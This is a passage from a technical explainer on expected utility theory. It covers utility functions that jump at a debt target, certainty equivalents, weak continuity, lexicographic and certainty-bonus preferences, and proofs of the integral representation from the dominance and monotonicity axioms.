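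The proof for simple lotteries used the Archimedean axiom but not the other two. Alaoui and Penta (2022) point out in *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure* that the standard axioms do not require $u$ to be continuous or concave.

### A debt that must be paid in full

Suppose the person in the running example owes 80 and will lose their house unless they can pay all of it. In that case, having 80 or more adds 20 to their utility.

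| Money (thousands of dollars) | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | just under 80 | 80 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility $u$ | 0 | 30 | 60 | 70 | just under 85 | 105 | 120 |

The debtor still ranks simple lotteries by the expected value of a function of money, so weak order, independence and the Archimedean axiom hold by the same proof as before. Monotonicity also holds, because $u$ is still increasing.

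A lottery that pays 80 with probability 5/7 and 60 otherwise has expected utility $\tfrac57 \times 105 + \tfrac27 \times 70 = 95$. Any amount below 80 has a utility below 85, and any amount from 80 up has a utility of at least 105. No sure amount has a utility of 95, so the lottery has no certainty equivalent. The debtor would refuse to sell it for 79,999 dollars but would sell it for 80,000, and they are not indifferent at any price.

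Many lotteries have no certainty equivalent. If the chance of 80 is $a$, with 60 otherwise, expected utility is $70 + 35a$. As $a$ rises from 0 towards 3/7, the certainty equivalent rises from 60 towards 80. When $a$ is at least 3/7 but less than 1, there is none. Reporting 80, the lowest price the debtor would accept, for all of these lotteries would treat them alike, even though the debtor prefers a 6/7 chance of 80 to a 4/7 chance. Without a certainty equivalent there is no risk premium either. Matching probabilities still exist. The debtor is indifferent between the lottery with expected utility 95 and a 95/120 chance, about 79%, of getting 100 with nothing otherwise.

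*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) points out that a continuity axiom requires particular lotteries to exist, while a certainty equivalent requires a particular outcome to exist. In the debtor's case, all the lotteries that continuity requires exist, but some of the outcomes needed as certainty equivalents do not.

For a nondecreasing $u$, every simple lottery has a certainty equivalent exactly when $u$ has no jumps. If $u$ jumps, some lottery with two prizes has an expected utility inside the gap that no sure amount gives. If $u$ has no jumps, it takes every value between its values at the lottery's lowest and highest prizes, including the expected utility. So assuming that all lotteries have certainty equivalents rules out jumps. Delbaen and colleagues write that Kolmogorov, Nagumo and de Finetti made this assumption in the 1930s, when they derived an expected-utility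 formula with a continuous, increasing $u$ from a theory of averages.

Delbaen and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which utility is 0 for negative amounts, 1 from 0 to 1 inclusive, and 2 above 1. Expected utility can then be any number from 0 to 2, but the utility of a sure amount can only be 0, 1 or 2, so a lottery with any other expected utility has no certainty equivalent. The debtor's utility curve has only one jump and rises everywhere else, but Delbaen and colleagues note that one jump is enough to leave some lotteries without a certainty equivalent.

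The two jumps in their example also differ in kind. The person only has to reach 0 to get the first increase in utility, but has to exceed 1 to get the second. Utility is 0 just below 0, 1 at both 0 and 1, and 2 just above 1. The debtor's jump is like the one at 0, since exactly 80 settles the debt, so 80 is the smallest amount that saves the house. If the debtor instead had to outbid a rival who offers 80, there would be no smallest winning bid, because any bid above 80 could be lowered slightly and still win.

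A casino that offered every fair gamble would restore the debtor's certainty equivalents. The debtor would then value money by the least concave cover of the new curve, which has no jump. The cover follows $u$ up to 40, runs straight from there to 80 with a slope of 1.125, and follows $u$ again from 80 on. With 60, the debtor would bet 20 on a fair coin toss, ending with 80 or 40, for an expected utility of 82.5. The lottery with a 5/7 chance of 80 would be worth exactly its average payout to the debtor, about 74,300 dollars, because the cover is straight between 40 and 80.

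### Aspiration levels

The debtor's choices also follow from a different description of what they care about. Enrico Diecidue and Jeroen van de Ven, in *Aspiration level, probability of success and failure, and expected utility* (2008), study someone who looks at expected utility and also at the overall probability of reaching a target. If $v$ is a continuous utility function, $\mu$ a weight on success and $\lambda$ a weight on failure, such a person could value a lottery at

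$$\sum_x p(x)\,v(x) + \mu\,P(\text{success}) - \lambda\,P(\text{failure}).$$

The probabilities of success and failure are sums of $p(x)$ over the amounts that count as each, so we can move the weights inside the first sum. The result is ordinary expected utility with $u(x) = v(x) + \mu$ for successes and $u(x) = v(x) - \lambda$ for failures, so utility jumps at the target. In the example, the old expected utility of the 5/7 lottery is about 80.7, and adding 20 times its 5/7 chance of success gives 95 again. If reaching the target exactly counts as success, only the sum $\mu + \lambda$ affects choices, because the two probabilities add up to one. If it counts as neither success nor failure, utility jumps by $\lambda$ when the amount reaches the target and by $\mu$ when it exceeds the target.

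Diecidue and van de Ven point out that an aspiration level can explain choices that conflict with the mean-variance approach, which ranks prospects by average payout and spread. The debtor, for example, prefers a 60% chance of 80, with 70 otherwise (expected utility 94), to a sure 78 (83.5), although the sure amount pays 2 more on average and carries no risk. Without the debt, they would choose the sure 78.

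Alaoui and Penta object that the key axioms in the 2008 model are continuity properties of the utility function itself rather than conditions on choices. They supply conditions on choices by looking at how a person's attitude to risk changes around the target. In gambles between 70 and 90, the debtor prefers a 40% chance of 90 (expected utility 91.5) to its average of 78 for sure (utility 83.5). With a 60% chance of 90, they prefer the sure average of 82 (106.5) to the gamble (98.5). The preference switches at a 50% chance, where the average becomes large enough to pay the debt. Below that, the debtor can pay only by winning the gamble.

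Alaoui and Penta distinguish two versions of this flip. In *failure avoidance*, it occurs for every result just short of the target, paired with any sufficiently small success. In *success attachment*, it occurs for every result just past the target, paired with any sufficiently small failure. If $u$ is continuous, failure avoidance requires its slope to fall at the target and success attachment requires its slope to rise, so nobody can display both at the same target. They show that, given the axioms and monotonicity, a person displays both at some amount exactly when $u$ jumps there, provided the curve near that amount isn't infinitely steep and doesn't switch between convex and concave on either side.

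The size of a jump depends on the units of utility, so "20" means little by itself. Dividing it by the slope of the curve gives an amount of money. For the debtor this is $20/0.75$, or about 26,700 dollars, the extra money that would be worth as much as clearing the debt if every extra dollar were worth what a dollar is worth near the target. In the supplement to the journal version of their paper, Alaoui and Penta use this ratio first when they rank people by success attachment. They build the ranking from lotteries that have a certainty equivalent, because some lotteries have none when utility jumps.

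*Non-Concave Utility Maximization with Transaction Costs* (2023) models an investor whose utility jumps when wealth reaches a target. Below the target, the investor takes risks to reach it, but cuts borrowing to avoid bankruptcy when wealth is close to zero. Doubling the size of the jump makes the investor's trades more like those of someone who cares only about reaching the target.

The evidence that people's utility curves jump is mixed. In support, Alaoui and Penta cite Payne's 2005 experiments, which were later replicated, and a study of marathon runners. They also cite fund managers' behaviour around a benchmark return, but add that the managers' pay may jump there too. Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven (2015), in *No aspiration to win?*, ran two experiments designed to detect a jump at zero, between losing and winning, and found none with either simple or complex lotteries. Zero is a convenient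 target for theorists to assume, so this result doesn't tell us much about targets that people have reasons to care about, such as a debt.

### Why weak continuity rules out jumps

The debtor violates weak continuity. Every sure amount below 80 is worse than the lottery worth 95, but the sure amounts 79.9, 79.99, 79.999, ... converge to a sure 80, which is better than the lottery. The same argument rules out every jump. *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* (Hosoya, 2023) gives a proof for very general sets of prizes and names Jean-Michel Grandmont's 1972 article, *Continuity properties of a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility*, as the representative earlier result. For money, the proof assumes weak order, independence and weak continuity, and takes four steps.

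1. *A utility function exists.* Let $p \succ q \succ r$. As $a$ tends to 1, the mixture $ap + (1-a)r$ converges weakly to $p$. If all these mixtures were at most as good as $q$, then $p$ would be too, by weak continuity, and it isn't. So some mixture with $a$ below 1 is better than $q$. In the same way, some mixture with $a$ above 0 is worse. This is the Archimedean axiom, and the theorem for simple lotteries supplies $u$.
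2. *Suppose $u$ jumps.* Then for some amount $x$ and some $\varepsilon > 0$, there are amounts $x_1, x_2, \dots$ tending to $x$ whose utilities all stay more than $\varepsilon$ above $u(x)$, or all stay more than $\varepsilon$ below it. Take the first case.
3. *Put a lottery in the gap.* Let $P$ pay $x_1$ with probability $t$ and $x$ otherwise. Its expected utility is $u(x) + t\,[u(x_1) - u(x)]$. Choose $t$ above 0 but so small that this is less than $u(x) + \varepsilon$.
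4. *Take the limit.* Every $x_n$ is better than $P$, and the sure amounts $x_n$ converge weakly to a sure $x$. By weak continuity, $x$ is at least as good as $P$. But $P$ has a higher expected utility than $x$, so $P \succ x$, which is a contradiction.

In the other case, the utilities of $x_1, x_2, \dots$ stay below $u(x)$. The lottery $P$ is then worse than $x$ and better than every $x_n$, and taking the limit gives the same contradiction. The debtor is an example of this case.

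Step 3 needs independence because it lets us place a lottery at any utility level inside the gap. We could not detect a jump from the ranking of sure amounts alone, because the debtor ranks them as anyone who prefers more money to less does, and a linear utility function represents that ranking.

Conversely, if money runs from 0 to 100 and $u$ is continuous, the preferences are weakly continuous. This is because $u$ is then bounded, so its expected value converges whenever lotteries converge weakly. If gains have no ceiling, weak continuity also requires $u$ to be bounded, because a tiny chance of an enormous prize counts as a small change in the weak topology.

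### Is weak continuity a demand of rationality?

One argument for weak continuity is that nobody measures money or probabilities with perfect accuracy. If an undetectably small change in a prize reverses someone's preference, they can't reliably act on that preference. Weak continuity also guarantees certainty equivalents when the range of money is bounded, and for a long time it was a convenient way to extend expected utility to lotteries with infinitely many prizes.

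But convenience isn't a reason for a person to change their preferences. Delbaen and colleagues call weak continuity "truly questionable from a normative viewpoint" and primarily technical. They grant that the Archimedean axiom is just as hard to test, but think it has some appeal because it only requires regular behaviour along the line of mixtures between two given lotteries. Weak continuity requires it across all lotteries at once, under a loose notion of closeness. On a stricter notion, two lotteries are close only if they give nearly the same probability to every set of amounts. A sure 79.99 and a sure 80 are then as far apart as two lotteries can be, and the debtor's preferences are continuous.

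Spinu and Wakker (2012), in *Expected Utility without Continuity*, add that once the other axioms are assumed, it is hard to say which observations continuity rules out. They conclude that continuity is less innocuous than Kenneth Arrow and Jacques Drèze suggested in treating it as merely technical. They cite David Schmeidler's 1971 theorem that on a range without breaks, such as an interval of money, transitive preferences must be complete if they are continuous in a suitable sense and rank at least one option above another. Someone who accepts continuity there as a technicality therefore also accepts completeness, which Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, regards as the most questionable condition in decision theory.

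No finite set of choices can show that $u$ jumps. We could replace the debtor's jump with a steep ramp that rises by 20 over the last hundredth of a cent before 80,000 dollars, and every choice between lotteries with prizes in whole cents would stay the same. If money comes only in whole cents, no sequence of different amounts can approach 80,000 dollars, so every $u$ is continuous and the debtor satisfies weak continuity with the same preferences. It is hard to regard weak continuity as a requirement of rationality when the debtor satisfies or violates it depending on whether we allow fractions of a cent. But some lotteries have no certainty equivalent for the debtor on either model of money, and the debtor has a good reason for this.

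### Avoiding ruin first

Some preferences that sound similar do violate the axioms. Suppose a person prefers whichever lottery has the smaller chance of leaving them with nothing, and compares average payouts only to break ties. Such preferences are called *lexicographic* because they work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

Suppose a person prefers the lottery with the lower chance of ruin and, when those chances are equal, the one with the higher average. These preferences satisfy weak order and independence, because mixing two lotteries with the same third one keeps the order of their ruin chances and, if these are equal, the order of their averages. But the preferences violate the Archimedean axiom. The person prefers a sure 100 to a sure 60, and a sure 60 to ending with nothing, which is ruin. Every mixture of 100 and nothing carries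 some risk of ruin, so it is worse than the sure 60. No real-valued utility function can represent these preferences.

Two numbers can represent preferences that put avoiding ruin ahead of any gain in average payout. Each lottery is assigned its chance of avoiding ruin and its average payout, and the average payout matters only when two lotteries have the same chance of avoiding ruin. Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, proves a theorem of this kind for incomparably good prizes, meaning that the slightest chance of one beats every lottery without it. He keeps completeness, transitivity and independence, but requires the Archimedean axiom only among lotteries over ordinary prizes. The preferences can then be represented by lists of numbers compared in dictionary order, or by a single utility function that may take infinite values. Reversing every preference gives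 the version for incomparably bad prizes, such as ruin. Herzberg's examples include military strategy, where a commander may be ready to risk nearly everything to win a war and all supplies to save manpower, and Pascal's wager, in which salvation has infinite utility. He notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern recognised that such utilities were possible.

A large jump can look much like this. If the utility of having nothing on the original curve is lowered from 0 to −1,000,000, the person would exchange a sure 60 for a gamble on 100 or nothing only if the chance of ruin were below about 1 in 33,000. That is extreme caution, but it satisfies every axiom. With a large enough drop, expected utility can reproduce any finite list of choices by the person who avoids ruin first. But as the chance of ruin shrinks, the person with the jump eventually takes the gamble, while the other refuses it even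 at one in a trillion. That policy is hard to live by, because everyday acts such as crossing a road carry some risk of ruin.

### A bonus for certainty

Unlike a jump in money, a jump in probability can violate independence. Suppose someone ranks risky lotteries by expected utility, using the original curve, but adds a bonus of 5 to every sure amount because they like to know what they will get. A sure 60 is worth 75 to them, including the bonus, and a 72% chance of 100 is worth 72, so they take the sure amount. Mixing each option equally with a sure 0 gives a 50% chance of 60, worth 35, and a 36% chance of 100, worth 36, so their preference reverses.

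The Archimedean axiom fails too. A sure 60 (worth 75) is better than a 72% chance of 100 (worth 72), which is better than a sure 0 (worth 5). The axiom then requires some mixture of 60 and 0 to be better than the 72% chance of 100, but every such mixture loses the bonus and is worth less than 70.

Worse, the bonus violates monotonicity. The person prefers a sure 60 to an even chance of 60 or 62, which is worth only 70.75 to them, although the lottery never pays less. The problem doesn't depend on the curve or on the size of the bonus. Let $v(x)$ be the value of a sure $x$ and let $u$ be the utility for risky lotteries. A lottery that pays $x$ with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and a larger amount $y$ otherwise must be at least as good as a sure $x$, so

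$$(1-\varepsilon)\,u(x) + \varepsilon\,u(y) \ge v(x).$$

Since this holds for every small $\varepsilon$, $u(x) \ge v(x)$. Replacing $y$ with a smaller amount gives $u(x) \le v(x)$. Monotonicity therefore rules out a bonus or a penalty, except perhaps at the smallest and largest amounts. Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004) prove in *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* that this kind of model must violate stochastic dominance. They suggest that such results may explain why economists discussed the pleasure of gambling for over a century without formalising it. Someone who gambles because $u$ has a convex stretch or a jump can satisfy every axiom, but someone who gambles because risk itself is fun almost unavoidably violates transitivity or dominance.

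People may still have such preferences. In the experiments of *Uncertainty Equivalents*, a working paper on where the independence axiom fails, expected utility did well when no option was close to certain, but failed near certainty for about 40% of subjects. A model with a direct preference for certainty explained the data most simply. Schmidt (2001), in *Certainty Preference and the Arrow-Pratt Measure*, uses a model of this type that matches expected utility in all choices that don't involve certainty, and shows how to measure the preference for certainty the way economists measure risk aversion. But Lucia (2023), in *What Drives Violations of the Independence Axiom?*, found that subjects mostly violated expected utility in the opposite direction, by choosing risky lotteries over certain amounts. Subjects who answered quickly and felt confident about a choice were more likely to satisfy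 independence. Some violations may therefore come from subjects' uncertainty about their own preferences, which a bonus for certainty would not capture.

### Choices without given probabilities

One branch of the theory does assume continuity in money, because it has to derive a person's probabilities as well as their utilities. So far the description of each lottery has included the probabilities. Often nobody knows them, as when a farmer chooses between crops whose profits depend on whether the summer is wet or dry. The axioms then apply to *acts*, which assign an amount of money to each state of the world.

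The von Neumann–Morgenstern proof uses probabilities to measure utility. With two states and no dice, only the amounts of money can vary, and if the utility curve has too many jumps, varying them doesn't pin down the probabilities of the states. Suppose the farmer's utility is 1 from 80 up and 0 below, and the farmer would rather receive 80 only in a wet summer than 80 only in a dry one. This shows that the farmer thinks a wet summer more likely. But the farmer would make the same choices between acts whether its probability was 51% or 99%, so preferences can't determine it.

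Wakker calls the usual remedy the connected topology approach. Its continuity condition requires that, for any finite list of events and any act, the assignments of amounts to those events that are at least as good as the act form a closed set, and that those at most as good do too. Utility is then continuous, its values fill an interval, and we can measure it by trading money in one state against money in another. Suppose wet and dry summers are equally likely, and a farmer with the original running curve gets 60 if it is wet and 40 if it is dry. If we lower the dry payment to 20, we have to raise the wet payment to 100 to make up for it, because both changes are worth 30 units of utility. For a farmer with the debtor's curve, no wet payment exactly makes up for the loss, because a payment just under 80 is too little and 80 is too much.

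This method can work even if utility is not continuous. We can measure a single jump using the other state. For example, a rise from 20 to 33.3 in a dry summer roughly offsets a fall from 80 to just under 80 in a wet one. Requiring the whole curve to be continuous is a simple way to guarantee that the method works without having to locate any jumps.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory also has no given probabilities, but it bases its measurements on the states. He assumed that we can divide the world into ever less likely events, for example by adding the results of more and more coin tosses to a description of the weather. According to Wakker, Savage's approach needs a fine division of states, whereas the connected topology approach needs a fine range of consequences, which money usually provides.

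## How is the theorem proved for every lottery over a bounded range of money?

The proof for simple lotteries removes prizes one at a time until a single prize is left. With infinitely many prizes this never ends, and in some lotteries no single prize has a positive probability, so there is none to remove. Suppose a lottery is equally likely to pay any amount from 0 to 100. This *uniform lottery* has a 20% chance of paying between 40 and 60, but its chance of paying any exact amount, such as 50, is zero. Economists use such lotteries whenever they treat the return on an investment as a continuous variable.

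Let money run from 0 to 100 again, in thousands of dollars, and let the lotteries be all probability distributions over that range. The three axioms still give an affine function $U$ that represents the preferences, because constructing $U$ involves only comparing and mixing lotteries. For simple lotteries, $U$ is expected utility. We still have to show that for every lottery $p$,

$$U(p) = \int u(x)\,dp(x).$$

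The integral is the probability-weighted average of $u$. For a bounded $u$, Fishburn defines it by approximating $u$ from below with functions that take finitely many values, whose averages are ordinary sums. For the uniform lottery, it is the average height of the curve. In the running example, the curve has an average height of 30 between 0 and 40, 65 between 40 and 60, and 85 between 60 and 100, so the integral is $0.4 \times 30 + 0.2 \times 65 + 0.4 \times 85 = 59$.

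### Why the three axioms no longer suffice

The three axioms don't imply that the person values the uniform lottery at 59. Spinu and Wakker explain that this is because lotteries with infinitely many prizes are linearly independent of the sure amounts. No finite mixture of sure amounts gives the uniform lottery, so the utilities of sure amounts do not determine its utility.

We can see how much freedom this leaves by splitting a lottery into two parts. One part consists of the single amounts that have a positive probability. The other part spreads its probability so thinly that no single amount has any. Let $s(p)$ be the total probability of the spread-out part, which is 0 for a simple lottery and 1 for the uniform lottery. Choose any number $k$ and let

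$$U(p) = \sum_x p(x)\,u(x) + k\,s(p).$$

Mixing two lotteries averages both the probability of each single amount and $s$, so $U$ is affine. Its ranking therefore satisfies weak order, independence and the Archimedean axiom for every $k$. With $k = 1{,}000$, the person in the running example prefers the uniform lottery to a sure 100, even though the lottery can't pay more than 100. Setting $k = 59$ gives the uniform lottery the right value, but it also gives that value to a lottery spread evenly between 0 and 1 and to one spread evenly between 99 and 100.

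Fishburn's counterexample has this form, with $k = 0$. Money runs from 0 to 1, and $u$ is −1 below one half and 1 at or above it. The person ranks lotteries by $U(p) = \sum_x p(x)u(x)$, which includes only the prizes with positive probability. The lottery spread evenly between one half and 1 has an expected utility of 1, because every prize has a utility of 1, but its $U$ is 0 because no prize has a positive probability.

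This ranking violates monotonicity. A sure payment of one half has a $U$ of 1, so the person prefers it to a lottery that never pays less and almost always pays more. A lottery spread evenly between 0 and 0.49 has a $U$ of 0, and a sure 0.49 has a $U$ of −1, so the person also prefers that lottery to getting its best prize for certain.

If we round every prize of the lottery between one half and 1 down to two decimal places, we get a simple lottery with 50 prizes and a $U$ of 1. Rounding down to ten decimal places also gives a $U$ of 1. The unrounded lottery has a $U$ of 0, even though it is better than these rounded lotteries by any ordinary standard.

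Continuity under the strict notion of closeness, which compares the probabilities of every set of amounts, doesn't exclude the example. Fishburn's $U$ can be continuous in that sense since the uniform lottery isn't close to any simple lottery. A simple lottery gives probability 1 to some finite set of amounts, and the uniform lottery gives that set probability 0. Delbaen and colleagues prove that monotone preferences satisfying the three axioms are continuous in the strict sense, but note that they still need a separate argument to reach expected utility, because simple lotteries can't approximate the others in that sense. Weak continuity would exclude the example, since the rounded lotteries converge weakly to the unrounded one, but it would also exclude every $u$ with a jump.

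### The proof from dominance

Fishburn instead adds an axiom he calls dominance. Suppose lottery $p$ gives probability 1 to a set $A$ of amounts, and let $q$ be any lottery.

- If every amount in $A$ is at least as good as $q$, then $p$ is at least as good as $q$.
- If every amount in $A$ is at most as good as $q$, then $p$ is at most as good as $q$.

The reasoning is that if you would be happy to swap $q$ for whatever prize $p$ turns out to pay, you should be happy to swap $q$ for $p$ itself. Fishburn's counterexample fails this test because every prize between one half and 1 is exactly as good as a sure one half, but the lottery over those prizes is worse.

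For the proof, suppose that $u$ lies between 0 and 1, with $u(0) = 0$ and $u(100) = 1$. Choose a whole number $n$.

1. *Cut the prizes into bands.* Let $A_i$ be the set of amounts whose utility is above $(i-1)/n$ and at most $i/n$, for $i$ from 1 to $n$. Amounts with a utility of exactly 0 go into $A_1$. Every amount is now in exactly one band.
2. *Split the lottery.* Let $P_i$ be the probability that $p$ pays an amount in $A_i$, and let $p_i$ be the lottery $p$ conditional on that. Then $p$ is a mixture of the $p_i$ with weights $P_i$, so $U(p) = \sum_i P_i\,U(p_i)$. Bands with zero probability drop out.
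3. *Apply dominance in each band.* Let $q_i$ pay 100 with probability $i/n$ and 0 otherwise, so that $U(q_i) = i/n$. Every amount in $A_i$ is at least as good as $q_{i-1}$ and at most as good as $q_i$. By dominance the same is true of $p_i$, so $U(p_i)$ lies between $(i-1)/n$ and $i/n$.
4. *Add up.* It follows that

$$\sum_i P_i\,\frac{i-1}{n} \;\le\; U(p) \;\le\; \sum_i P_i\,\frac{i}{n}.$$

The integral of $u$ lies between the same two sums, because $u$ stays between $(i-1)/n$ and $i/n$ on each band. The two sums differ by $1/n$, since the $P_i$ add up to 1. Therefore $U(p)$ and the integral differ by at most $1/n$. This is true for every $n$, so they are equal.

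In the running example, utility runs from 0 to 100, so each of the ten bands is 10 units high. The amounts with utilities between 60 and 70 are those from 40 to 60, and the uniform lottery pays one of them with probability 0.2. Each of these amounts is at least as good as a 60% chance of 100 and at most as good as a 70% chance. Adding up all ten bands gives a value between 54 and 64 for the uniform lottery.

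The number of bands needed for a given accuracy depends only on the height of the utility curve, not on its shape. The debtor's utility jumps from 85 to 105 at 80, so no amount of money falls in the band from 90 to 100. An empty band has zero probability, so it does not affect the proof.

The proof also does not assume that more money is better, as long as $u$ is bounded and the sets $A_i$ have well-defined probabilities. An implausible example is a person whose utility is 1 for whole numbers of dollars and 0 otherwise. The uniform lottery pays a whole number of dollars with probability 0, so with probability 1 it pays an amount exactly as good as 50 cents. By dominance, the lottery is as good as 50 cents, so its utility is 0, which is also the value of the integral.

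The proof still works if the axiom applies only when every prize is strictly better, or every prize strictly worse, than $q$. Suppose every prize of $p$ is at least as good as $q$. If some lottery is worse than $q$, mixing a little of it into $q$ gives a lottery that is strictly worse than every prize, so $p$ is at least as good as this mixture. As the share of the worse lottery shrinks, the utility of the mixture tends to $U(q)$, so $U(p)$ is at least $U(q)$. If no lottery is worse than $q$, then $p$ is already at least as good as $q$. The same argument works with better and worse swapped. But the theorem fails if $q$ must also be a sure amount, because Fishburn's counterexample then satisfies the axiom. In that example, if every prize is strictly better than a sure amount $y$, then $y$ has utility −1 and every prize has utility 1. A lottery over such prizes never has a $U$ below 0, so it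 is better than $y$, as the axiom requires.

Step 2 requires the person to have preferences over the conditional lotteries $p_i$ as well as over $p$. Wakker avoids this assumption to require as few lotteries as possible. He keeps the bands but replaces the part of $p$ in each band with a gamble between the best and the worst amounts. Combining these gambles gives a simple lottery slightly worse than $p$ and another slightly better, with utilities that differ by $1/n$. Under his axiom, *conditional monotonicity*, $p$ is at least as good as a simple lottery if each part of $p$ pays only amounts at least as good as the matching part of that lottery, and likewise for "at most as good". The set of lotteries must contain every simple lottery but doesn't have to be closed under mixing. However, he does assume that every lottery is exactly as good as some simple one.

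### The proof from monotonicity

Delbaen and colleagues derive the same formula from monotonicity, which is easier to check than dominance because it requires a comparison only when one lottery first-order dominates the other.

The basic step is to round the prizes. Cut the range of money into slices with a grid $0 = x_0 < x_1 < \dots < x_n = 100$. Rounding each prize of $p$ down to the bottom of its slice gives a simple lottery that $p$ first-order dominates. Rounding each prize up to the top of its slice gives a simple lottery that dominates $p$. By monotonicity, $U(p)$ lies between the expected utilities of these two simple lotteries. So does the integral of $u$, because $u$ never falls. If $\alpha_r$ is the probability that $p$ pays an amount in the slice from $x_r$ up to but not including $x_{r+1}$ (the last slice includes 100), then $U(p)$ and the integral can differ by at most

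$$\sum_r \alpha_r\,[u(x_{r+1}) - u(x_r)].$$

With ten equal slices, the uniform lottery rounded down pays 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, each with probability 0.1. Its expected utility is 54. Rounded up, it pays 10, 20 and so on up to 100, with an expected utility of 64. Finer grids narrow the bounds:

| Slices | Original curve: lower bound | Original curve: upper bound | Debtor: lower bound | Debtor: upper bound |
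| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 54 | 64 | 58 | 70 |
| 100 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 63.7 |
| 1,000 | 58.95 | 59.05 | 62.95 | 63.07 |
| Limit | 59 | 59 | 63 | 63 |

All slices have the same probability here, so the gap between the bounds is the curve's total rise divided by the number of slices, whether the curve rises steadily or all at once. The debtor's jump of 20 adds 4 to the value of the uniform lottery, because the chance of getting at least 80,000 dollars is 20%. This raises the certainty equivalent from about 39,300 dollars to 46,000.

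The convex stretch also affects choices about lotteries with infinitely many prizes. A lottery spread evenly between 40 and 100 has an average payout of 70. On the original curve, the formula gives it an expected utility of $\tfrac13 \times 65 + \tfrac23 \times 85 \approx 78.3$, which is higher than $u(70) = 77.5$. The person therefore prefers this lottery to a sure 70, just as they prefer an even chance of 40 or 80 to a sure 60.

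### Jumps that coincide with a likely prize

Rounding alone doesn't always work. For the bidder who has to beat a rival's offer of 80, utility is 85 at exactly 80 and jumps by 20 immediately above it. Suppose a lottery pays exactly 80 with probability one half and is otherwise the uniform lottery. Rounding up moves that 50% chance to the next grid point, where utility is above 105. However fine the grid, this leaves a gap in expected utility of more than $0.5 \times 20 = 10$.

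We fix this by separating out the chance of exactly 80 before rounding. The lottery is an even mixture of a sure 80 and the uniform lottery, so $U$ is $\tfrac12 \times 85 + \tfrac12 \times 63 = 74$. The uniform lottery has utility 63 for both the bidder and the debtor, because their curves differ only at a single amount.

A curve can have infinitely many jumps, and we can't remove them all. But on a closed interval the jumps add up to no more than the curve's total rise, so only finitely many can be large. For example, a curve that rises by 120, like the debtor's, has at most six jumps of 20 or more. The general proof uses this fact. Let $\varepsilon$ be a small positive number.

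1. *Separate large jumps from small ones.* Choose a list of finitely many jump points $s_1, \dots, s_N$ so that all the other jumps together add up to at most $\varepsilon$.
2. *Take out the probability at the large jumps.* Let $\beta_k$ be the probability that $p$ pays exactly $s_k$. Then $p$ is a mixture of the sure amounts $s_k$, with weights $\beta_k$, and a remaining lottery $p'$ that gives each $s_k$ probability 0. Both $U$ and the integral average over this mixture, and they agree on sure amounts. So it is enough to show that they agree on $p'$. If the $\beta_k$ add up to 1, nothing remains and the proof is finished.
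3. *Round $p'$ up and down.* Use a grid that includes every $s_k$. As above, $U(p')$ and the integral differ by at most the sum over slices of probability times rise.
4. *Let the grid shrink.* Divide the rise of $u$ on each slice into three parts.
   - The continuous part of $u$ rises very little on any slice once the slices are narrow enough, so its contribution tends to 0.
   - The small jumps contribute at most $\varepsilon$ however we choose the grid.
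   - A large jump at $s_k$ affects only the slices that meet at $s_k$. Since $p'$ gives no probability to $s_k$ itself, the probability of these slices tends to 0 as they narrow. The number of large jumps stays at $N$ while the grid shrinks, so their total contribution tends to 0 too.

For a fine enough grid, the difference between $U(p')$ and the integral is therefore less than $3\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, the two are equal.

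The curve may also jump at the ends of the range, for example if having nothing is much worse than having a few dollars. Delbaen and colleagues treat this case separately, by setting aside the probability of the end points and approximating the rest with lotteries on slightly narrower ranges. The part they cut off matters little because its probability is small and its average utility lies between $u(0)$ and $u(100)$.

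If preferences over all lotteries on a closed interval satisfy the three axioms and monotonicity, expected utility with a nondecreasing $u$ represents them. The converse also holds, by the same algebra as for simple lotteries with integrals in place of sums. A continuous $u$ requires a further condition, and Hosoya shows that almost the same condition works for simple lotteries and for lotteries with bounded range.

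### Where countable additivity enters

Step 4 relies on *countable additivity*, which most textbooks include in the definition of a probability distribution. It means that for any infinite sequence of sets that don't overlap, the probability of getting an amount in one of them is the sum of their probabilities. Equivalently, if each set in an infinite sequence contains the next and no amount belongs to all of them, their probabilities tend to 0. The slices just below a jump at 80, such as 79.9 to 80 and 79.99 to 80, exclude 80 itself, so no amount belongs to all of them and their probabilities tend to 0.

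Some theories, such as Savage's, do without this property and guarantee only the weaker *finite additivity*, which means that probabilities add up for finitely many disjoint sets. The proof from monotonicity then fails.

Finite additivity allows a lottery that always pays less than 80 but, for every amount below 80, has a probability of 1 of paying more than that amount. Nobody could run such a lottery. For the debtor, the integral of $u$ is 85, since the utility of the prize is as close to 85 as we like with probability 1. Rounding the prizes down to a fine grid gives an expected utility of almost 85. Rounding them up gives prizes of at least 80, and so an expected utility of at least 105, however fine the grid is.

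Monotonicity therefore allows the debtor to value this lottery at 95. To extend this to all lotteries, let $\lambda(p)$ be the probability that remains in the slice just below 80 however narrow we make it, and let

$$U(p) = \int u\,dp + 10\,\lambda(p).$$

This $U$ is affine, because mixing lotteries averages their values of $\lambda$. It satisfies monotonicity, because moving probability from just below 80 to 80 or more loses a bonus of 10 and gains at least 20. It also equals expected utility for every countably additive lottery, because $\lambda$ is then 0.

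Dominance excludes this $U$. A 75% chance of 100, with nothing otherwise, is worth 90 to the debtor, more than the utility of any amount below 80, so the strange lottery can't be worth more than 90. The proof from dominance doesn't rely on shrinking the slices of money, so it works for finitely additive lotteries too. Wakker gives an example of the same kind, in which the possible prizes are −1, −1/2, −1/3 and so on, and 2, 3/2, 4/3 and so on. The person's preferences satisfy stochastic dominance, even though they value one lottery at 1/2 when every prize it can pay is worth more than 1.

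Fishburn also gives a weaker version of dominance, in which $q$ must be a sure amount. The debtor's strange valuation of 95 satisfies this version, because no sure amount has a utility between 85 and 105. He shows that the weaker version is enough to prove the theorem if every lottery is countably additive.

The following example shows why. Take the debtor and a lottery spread evenly between 60 and 80. Comparing it with a sure 80 shows only that its $U$ is at most 105. But we can cut off the amounts between $80 - \varepsilon$ and 80, which have a probability of $\varepsilon/20$. What is left is at most as good as a sure $80 - \varepsilon$, which has a utility below 85. So the $U$ of the whole lottery is at most

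$$\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{20}\right) \times 85 + \frac{\varepsilon}{20} \times 105,$$

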